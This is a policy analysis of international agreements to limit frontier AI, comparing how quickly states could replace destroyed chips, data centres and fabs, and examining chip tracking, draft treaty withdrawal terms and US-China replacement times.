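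Moving the chips adds some delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A state could probably reinstall stored chips about as quickly if the old building still had its cables and cooling. Which country holds the chips matters more than how far away they are, because a government can send trucks to a warehouse on its own territory on the day it leaves the agreement, but a foreign host would have to agree to give the chips back.

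### How readily buildings change use

If the accelerators stay inside, a data centre that has been switched to other computing is easy to switch back, like the bombers that the United States converted under New START. Meta, for example, uses many of its AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on its platforms. Outside estimates put these uses at about half of its AI computing in mid-2025, and Epoch AI thinks the company may since have shifted a good deal of that computing to developing advanced models. Such a shift mostly requires running different software.

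An owner that has replaced its accelerators with ordinary servers needs new chips and a refit to return to AI work. Epoch AI normally assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. A converted building would already have cooling and power, so the refit would probably take no more than about five months if the owner has the chips.

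Companies have converted buildings much less suited to AI than a former AI data centre would be. Colossus occupies a former Electrolux factory, and xAI had it running in 122 days after being told to expect 24 months, according to a report by the investment firm BOND. Cryptocurrency mines already have large power connections. In 2024 Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner, agreed to refit several of its sites for CoreWeave and expected the first to be operating about a year later. Mining machines tolerate interruptions and need to exchange little data with one another, so a mine usually lacks the cooling, backup power and fast cabling that AI requires. An AI data centre turned over to ordinary servers would already have more of this equipment, so it should be quicker to convert back.

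Demolishing the building would add more delay, though less than its size suggests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures for the fastest builds, which are about four months for a frontier data centre completed so far and 12 months for a planned site of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It recommends a four-month notice period on this basis. Across the large sites that Epoch AI tracks, however, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

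The building also costs less than the computing hardware inside it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Demolishing everything else would therefore destroy about a third of the investment.

A data centre's power supply may be harder to replace than its building. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build, and the largest American plants have historically taken two to six. An agreement could therefore slow the reopening of a data centre by assigning its electricity to homes and factories. A government that left the agreement could restore the supply, but only by cutting off the new users or building more capacity.

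### Why chips are easier to count than weights

Accelerators are easier to track than model weights, which can be copied at almost no cost, because every accelerator comes from a factory and can carry a serial number. Inspectors could also get most of the declarations they needed from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

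Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, works out how an international body could keep track of chips using methods adapted from nuclear inspections. In his hypothetical agreement, states report the location, type and serial number of every advanced AI chip, and report the machines that make them. Data-centre chips are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or briefly in transit between them. Baker also examines how a state might cheat.

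| What the state might do | How inspectors could notice |
|---|---|
| Make more chips than it reports | Instruments on the production machines, purchases of materials, and monitors at the factory gates |
| Build a secret factory | Satellite images, equipment suppliers' sales records, and inspections of suspicious sites |
| Remove chips from a declared data centre or store | Random checks of serial numbers, and cameras |
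| Divert chips during transport | Cameras on the journey, and checks at the destination |
| Pretend to destroy chips | Inspectors and cameras at the elimination facility |

An elimination facility would destroy chips that nobody was going to use again, perhaps to recycle the metal. The operator could report melting chips that it had sent elsewhere, so inspectors would watch a specified procedure, as they did with missiles under the INF Treaty. Baker's alternative is to store the chips until they are unusable or obsolete, and then destroy them. This would make theft at the last stage pointless, but the owner would have working chips until then, which is the opposite of front-loading.

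Random checks are efficient when a state has taken many chips. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing and inspectors ask to see n of them at random, the chance that they find a gap is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly sent 5,000 elsewhere, a check of 100 randomly chosen chips would have a 99.4 per cent chance of revealing this. If only 100 are missing, the same check would have less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. That is far too few chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but they could run a hidden copy of one for a small team.

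Baker tentatively calls the whole system highly reliable, because a cheat would have to get past at least five kinds of check and similar methods have worked well for nuclear weapons. One difference he notes is that enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, while chips have no obvious equivalent.

Checks at the factory would also miss the chips that companies have already bought. To find those, inspectors would depend on sales records, intelligence and visits to data centres. If the accounts left out 5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, a million would be missing, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Public information covers less than half of the world's AI computing. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44 per cent of the total. Governments can see more than that,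 but it would again be harder to establish that the accounts were complete than that they were correct.

### The price of 100,000 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, replacing 100,000 destroyed H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. That is about 3.5 per cent of the $89 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in July 2026, or about three days' sales.

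The largest AI cluster in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100s. A government that destroyed such a cluster could replace the chips for less than the price of one Columbia-class submarine. Each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much AI computing as the year before, so after two years newer chips with the same capacity would cost about $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a company needs about half a year to obtain tens of thousands of chips.

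Supply on this scale is no obstacle while the market is open. Makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, so 100,000 was about two days' shipments. The world stock roughly tripled that year, so makers sold around 13 million of the 20 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

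The capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its research last updated in November 2026. Google's chip shipments grew at about this rate, from just under a million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. If the whole industry also grew at this rate, chipmakers produced as much capacity in the first nine months of 2026 as they had sold in all previous years. Destroying every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025 would then have set total capacity back by less than a year.

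Destruction therefore has a lasting effect only if something also limits the supply of new chips. An agreement could limit most countries' supply by forbidding its members to sell chips to a state that leaves. Finland faced a similar obstacle when it wanted to buy landmines. A ban on sales would have much less effect on a state that makes its own chips.

Limits on supply would also shrink the stock of AI chips without destroying any. The chips generally last several years, according to Epoch AI, although people disagree about the exact figure. Faults are common in heavy use. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced about 9 per cent of its chips a year. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because engineers can often clear such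 faults without replacing anything.

If nobody made new accelerators, today's would gradually wear out. Destroying them in the first months of an agreement would remove them a few years sooner, which matters most if a state leaves early. After a decade, it might make hardly any difference whether the old chips had been destroyed or kept, unless they were in sealed storage, where unused chips may last longer.

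### Factories are slower to replace

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most difficult step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the circuit's pattern onto the wafer. One Dutch company, ASML, makes most of the advanced equipment, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates the following times for commercial projects.

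| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Receiving new equipment from ASML | 12 to 18 months |
| Substantially upgrading an existing fab | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced fab | 4 to 5 years |

Upgrading a fab takes longer than getting the machines delivered, because engineers have to install them and then reduce the share of faulty chips. Building a new fab takes around three years, and permits and other preparation can add more. These estimates apply only if the builder can buy the equipment. A state that could not buy from ASML would first have to develop its own lithography machines.

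A government in a hurry could beat some of these times, as xAI did with its data centre. But xAI assembled equipment that others had already made, whereas a fab needs far more specialised machines and years of experience in running them. Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* reports that the industry can make more AI chips, "but not quickly". One reason is that manufacturers fear having factories they cannot use seven or eight years from now.

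For accelerators, stopping production matters more than destroying existing stocks, the reverse of the priority for plutonium. Plutonium stocks are large and keep for a very long time, so demolishing the plants that made them achieves little at first. The stock of accelerators is small compared with factory output, and it ages fast. Destroying the accelerators but leaving the factories running would therefore have little effect after a year or so, while stopping the factories would have more effect each year.

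Stopping the factories that make AI chips is difficult because most of their output is for other uses, such as processors for phones and computers. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 per cent of advanced circuit production by value, according to Epoch AI. A factory could convert from AI chips to phone processors and later switch back without buying another lithography machine.

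The same four designers also used over 90 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly, and of the advanced packaging that joins the memory and processor into one unit. Closing those production lines would hurt phone makers much less. They may be the best target for early destruction under an agreement, although there seems to be no published estimate of how long a state would need to rebuild them.

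### What destruction would cost, and who would gain

Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025. Others use AI chips for biology research, for robotics, or to run models that are already public. Destroying chips to prevent the training of dangerous models would also end much of this work. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would mostly keep existing chips in use under supervision. They accept that it would forgo benefits from AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

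One rental deal suggests that a company could lose more from a year without its chips than it would pay to replace them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the first Colossus, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger successor. At Scher and colleagues' price, the chips in the first Colossus would cost about $9.4 billion new. The rent also covers power, buildings and part of the second site, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

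Destroying older chips would be much less of a sacrifice than destroying newer ones. By January 2026 the H100, Nvidia's main product two years earlier, brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A state that had to destroy a fixed number of accelerators would choose its oldest, which it might have retired soon anyway. The INF Treaty gave the Soviet Union credit for destroying SS-4 missiles that were already due for replacement.

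The rental market suggests that old chips are worth more than this turnover implies. The first Colossus dates from 2024, yet Anthropic rented all of it, and the hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply. An agreement could make the exchange fairer by setting its cuts in H100-equivalents, so that each old chip counted only for the computing it can do. It would still need to give less credit for chips close to failure.

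A rival is most likely to object about access to chip factories. According to Epoch AI, about 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China. If both countries destroyed all their chips, the United States would give up about seven times as much capacity as China. But it could recover much faster if the agreement collapsed, because Nvidia, Google and other American designers get nearly all their chips from Taiwan, while China might have to rely on its own factories.

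Those shares of the stock at the end of 2025 come to about 14.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2 million for China. Huawei, the only Chinese maker in Voronoi's figures, shipped 132,000 in the last quarter of that year. At that rate, it would need nearly four years to replace China's stock. The other makers together shipped about 4.4 million that quarter, and could replace the American stock in ten months if they sold everything to American customers. Huawei's output is likely to grow, and China has other chip designers, so the gap in replacement times would probably be smaller.

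The American advantage depends on Taiwan. If a war closed TSMC's factories, the United States would also be short of new chips, and both sides would have reason to regret the chips they had destroyed. Expecting such a war might make destroying chips seem less dangerous to the Chinese government and more dangerous to the American one.

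## Where draft AI agreements place irreversible steps

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement, written by Scher and colleagues in 2025, lets member states keep their working chips and makes a state give them up only when it leaves. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Earlier drafts include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

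No government has adopted any of these texts. They are evidence of what specialists would try, but nobody knows whether it would work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

### The first 120 days

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of its Executive Council. Each country in the agreement would have 120 days after it takes effect to find every cluster on its territory with more capacity than 16 H100s, list the chips by type, location and serial number, and gather them at declared sites open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, keep their present owners, and continue running existing models.

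New training would have two limits, at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The times below use Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic assumptions about how efficiently the chips run.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time to reach the upper limit with 16 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | About a week | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | 2 years | Under 3 hours |
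| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | No limit to reach | No limit to reach |

Training on 16 chips is slow enough that the draft ignores smaller clusters. But the training limits would give little protection after a state leaves, because a state that kept one cluster of 100,000 chips could break the upper limit in an afternoon. In a year it could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

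Gathering the chips is reversible, since their owner can move them again. But the other members would still know how many chips the state had and where it had kept them, much as the Baruch Plan's survey would have permanently revealed Soviet secrets. Scher and colleagues also want the chips in a few known places so that other states could disable them more easily.

The draft does provide for some destruction. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors have overseen their destruction and the agreement's technical body has certified it. This guards against the faked destruction that Baker describes, but destroying these chips removes little useful capacity.

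The rules on production could matter more. Any factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If the United States and China both agreed, the Executive Council could also choose to cap yearly production, so that no member builds up a surplus that would help it after leaving.

### Why the draft keeps the chips

In a talk published as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared decommissioning a data centre with the cuts under the START treaties. His draft doesn't require members to decommission any data centres while they stay in the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and closing the factories that make them, and estimated that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided this delay was not clearly worth the loss of today's AI services, because they think inspectors can track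 chips and check how owners use them.

The ten-year estimate assumes that the whole supply chain is gone. If only the chips were gone, a state that could still buy new ones might need only months. The case for keeping the chips also depends on inspections and enforcement continuing to work, and a state that leaves can end the inspections.

### Destroying chips on the way out

Article XV of the draft allows a member to withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months, it must either send its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into custody approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. This is exit-triggered elimination, meaning that a state must destroy or remove equipment only once it gives notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond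 the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

This arrangement would be easier to sign than front-loaded elimination, because nobody loses a working chip while the agreement lasts. But it depends on a government handing over its chips just after deciding that staying in the agreement endangers its supreme interests. If the government is leaving because it wants more advanced AI, handing them over would defeat the purpose. It might comply if it were leaving for another reason, such as the cost of inspections.

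A state could also stall for a year and then be out, because Article XV does not make its release conditional on the chips being gone. The United States or China could use its seat on the Executive Council, which normally acts only by consensus, to block every proposed place of custody. Because giving notice triggers the loss of its chips, a state that wants to leave has a reason to cheat secretly first, as the United States says Russia did under the INF Treaty.

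If a state kept its chips and used them for banned work, other members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These would normally follow sanctions and other pressure, and could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a similar arrangement, in which countries threaten sabotage to restrain one another until they can agree on a shared way to switch AI development off.

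Such threats might persuade a small country that imports its chips. A strike on the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so Article XV is weakest against the two states with the most chips. The article would still give useful warning, because inspectors would already be at the sites. If no chips had moved after two months, the other members would have ten more months to prepare.

Front-loaded elimination avoids the problem of refusal, but it protects the others only until the state can replace its chips.

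### Switches, licences and foreign hosts

Scher and colleagues list three stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a fourth, in which only countries that accept international safeguards could import advanced chips. All four are meant to work without the leaving state's consent.

| Arrangement | What the others do if a state refuses to comply | How the state might resist |
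|---|---|---|
| Mutual off-switches | Permanently shut down its clusters | Block the signal, or remove the switches beforehand |
| Licences from several states | Stop renewing them, so the chips stop working | Forge licences, save up unused ones, or alter the chips |
| Chips kept in a third country | Ask the host to confiscate or destroy them | Threaten or bribe the host |
| Import ban | Refuse to sell it new chips | Use the chips it has, make its own, or smuggle |

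An off-switch that stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving is better than one that waits for a shutdown signal, which the owner can easily defeat by cutting the cable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version of this design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. In a related design, sensors that detect tampering can blow microscopic fuses and permanently disable the chip.

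Mutual off-switches would also be dangerous while the agreement was working. Either government could use its switch in an unrelated quarrel, and each might want to use its switch first if it expected the other to. A single international authority would remove that incentive, but many states would refuse to give anyone so much power over them.

Licences are less drastic because the other states can renew them later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies forged licences as a key risk.

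How much computing a state could do after the others cut it off depends on how long its last licences run. With week-long licences, 100,000 H100s could still do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 60 times the draft's upper limit. To keep them below that limit, the licences would have to run out in less than three hours. Every user of the chips would then depend on a licensing system that could fail several times a day.

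Keeping chips in a third country needs no new technology, and their owner could use them remotely until the host cut the connection. Russia kept Iran's uranium out of Iran's reach, but few countries could resist the United States or China for long, and those that could might want the chips for themselves. Electricity would be another obstacle, since America's chips at the end of 2025 would need about 10 gigawatts before cooling if they were all H100s.

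Switches and licences also could not be ready in the first months of an agreement. Scher and colleagues expect chip controls that can withstand a capable government to take two to five years to develop. They hope that engineers could then add them to existing chips in one or two more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that engineers could probably develop and test one design in under two years. Until such controls were in place, a state that refused to cooperate would keep any working chips on its territory unless somebody took or destroyed them by force.

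Even perfect locks would apply only to chips that have them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that a state with its own factories could gradually leave an agreement by making unlocked chips, but argues that this would give the others time to react. It suggests spreading the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make advanced chips alone. Belfield's import ban relies on the supply chain already being narrow, with only one to three companies involved in many steps. The controlled nuclear goods he compares these steps with have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

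### An agreement meant to end

Finke, in a paper for a July 2026 workshop, starts from a similar limit on training but gives more attention to how the agreement should end. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose "relaxation conditions" that must be met before the limit rises. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

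A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to rival the leaders and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before it was finished. Twelve months might be too long, and a duty to destroy their own chips during that time would make things worse.

Scher and colleagues worry mainly about the state that leaves, while Finke worries more about the dangers that state may face. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in most other countries and to hold back the rest with export controls and, if necessary, force. Finke assumes a more pessimistic case, in which a country outside the agreement might catch up and members cannot switch off one another's chips. If there were no such country, he would drop the right to withdraw.

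A government that expects to resume AI development in five years has reason to keep its chips, while one that wants a lasting ban has more to gain from destroying chips, because a member that later changed its mind would need time to replace them. The two governments could sign the same limit on training and still disagree about steps that would be hard to undo.

The disagreement over existing chips may be smaller than it looks. Most of today's chips will be worn out or outdated in five years, so keeping them would do little for a government that waited the full term. Giving them up would matter mainly if the government left early or wanted to run services on them in the meantime. Factories and trained engineers matter much more to a government that plans to resume, and it would probably resist most strongly when asked to give those up.

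Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, but they would keep the chips because they are useful now. They also expect development to resume once researchers have had years of success in making AI systems safe. A government can therefore support a very long ban and still oppose destroying chips early.

### Testing a schedule for the United States and China

Suppose the two countries agree to destroy half of their AI chips within a year, in two equal steps, and the agreement collapses as soon as they finish. The table uses the estimates for the end of 2025 and assumes neither country adds chips during the year. Both stocks and production have grown since then, so the ratios matter more than the totals.

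| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start, in H100-equivalents | 14.4 million | 2.0 million |
| After six months | 10.8 million | 1.5 million |
| After one year | 7.2 million | 1.0 million |
| New supply each quarter after the collapse | Up to 4.4 million, mostly made in Taiwan | 132,000 from Huawei |
| Time to regain the starting stock | About 5 months | Almost 2 years |

China would have good reason to reject this schedule, even though the cuts look fair. Five months after the collapse, the United States would have all its capacity back, and its lead would have grown from about seven to one to about twelve to one.

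Cutting both countries to a million H100-equivalents each would not help for long. The United States would have to destroy 13.4 million, worth over $400 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, but within three months of the agreement collapsing it could again have nearly five times China's capacity. To make both countries wait two years after the original cuts, the agreement would have to reduce the supply of chips available to the United States by nearly four fifths without restricting Huawei's output. Washington seems very unlikely to accept that.

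The result changes if outside suppliers refuse to sell to whichever country leaves. The United States would then lose most of its supply, while China would still have Huawei. Scher and colleagues include such a rule in their draft, which would normally require members to deny chips to non-members. They suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. But Taiwan depends on American support for its security, so Beijing would probably doubt that Taiwan would cut off the United States.

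Undeclared chips would be Washington's main worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A million undeclared chips would double what China had left after the first year.

These figures are a reason to deal with suppliers before stocks. If the two countries first agreed on production limits and on who could buy chips if the agreement collapsed, each could judge what it would risk by destroying its own chips. An agreement that started with destroying chips would produce quick, visible results, but China would bear most of the risk.

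### What the two governments are discussing

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents would advance the dialogue at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

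The plans Bessent described would not limit training or remove any chips. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. These positions fall far short of a schedule that would have the United States destroy millions of chips, or of Article XV, which would have it disarm if it left.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and sketched six stages by which governments might reach an agreement. The second stage includes secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials. Members would not have to gather their chips at monitored sites until the fourth stage, after the two countries had tested ways to check how each other's chips were used.
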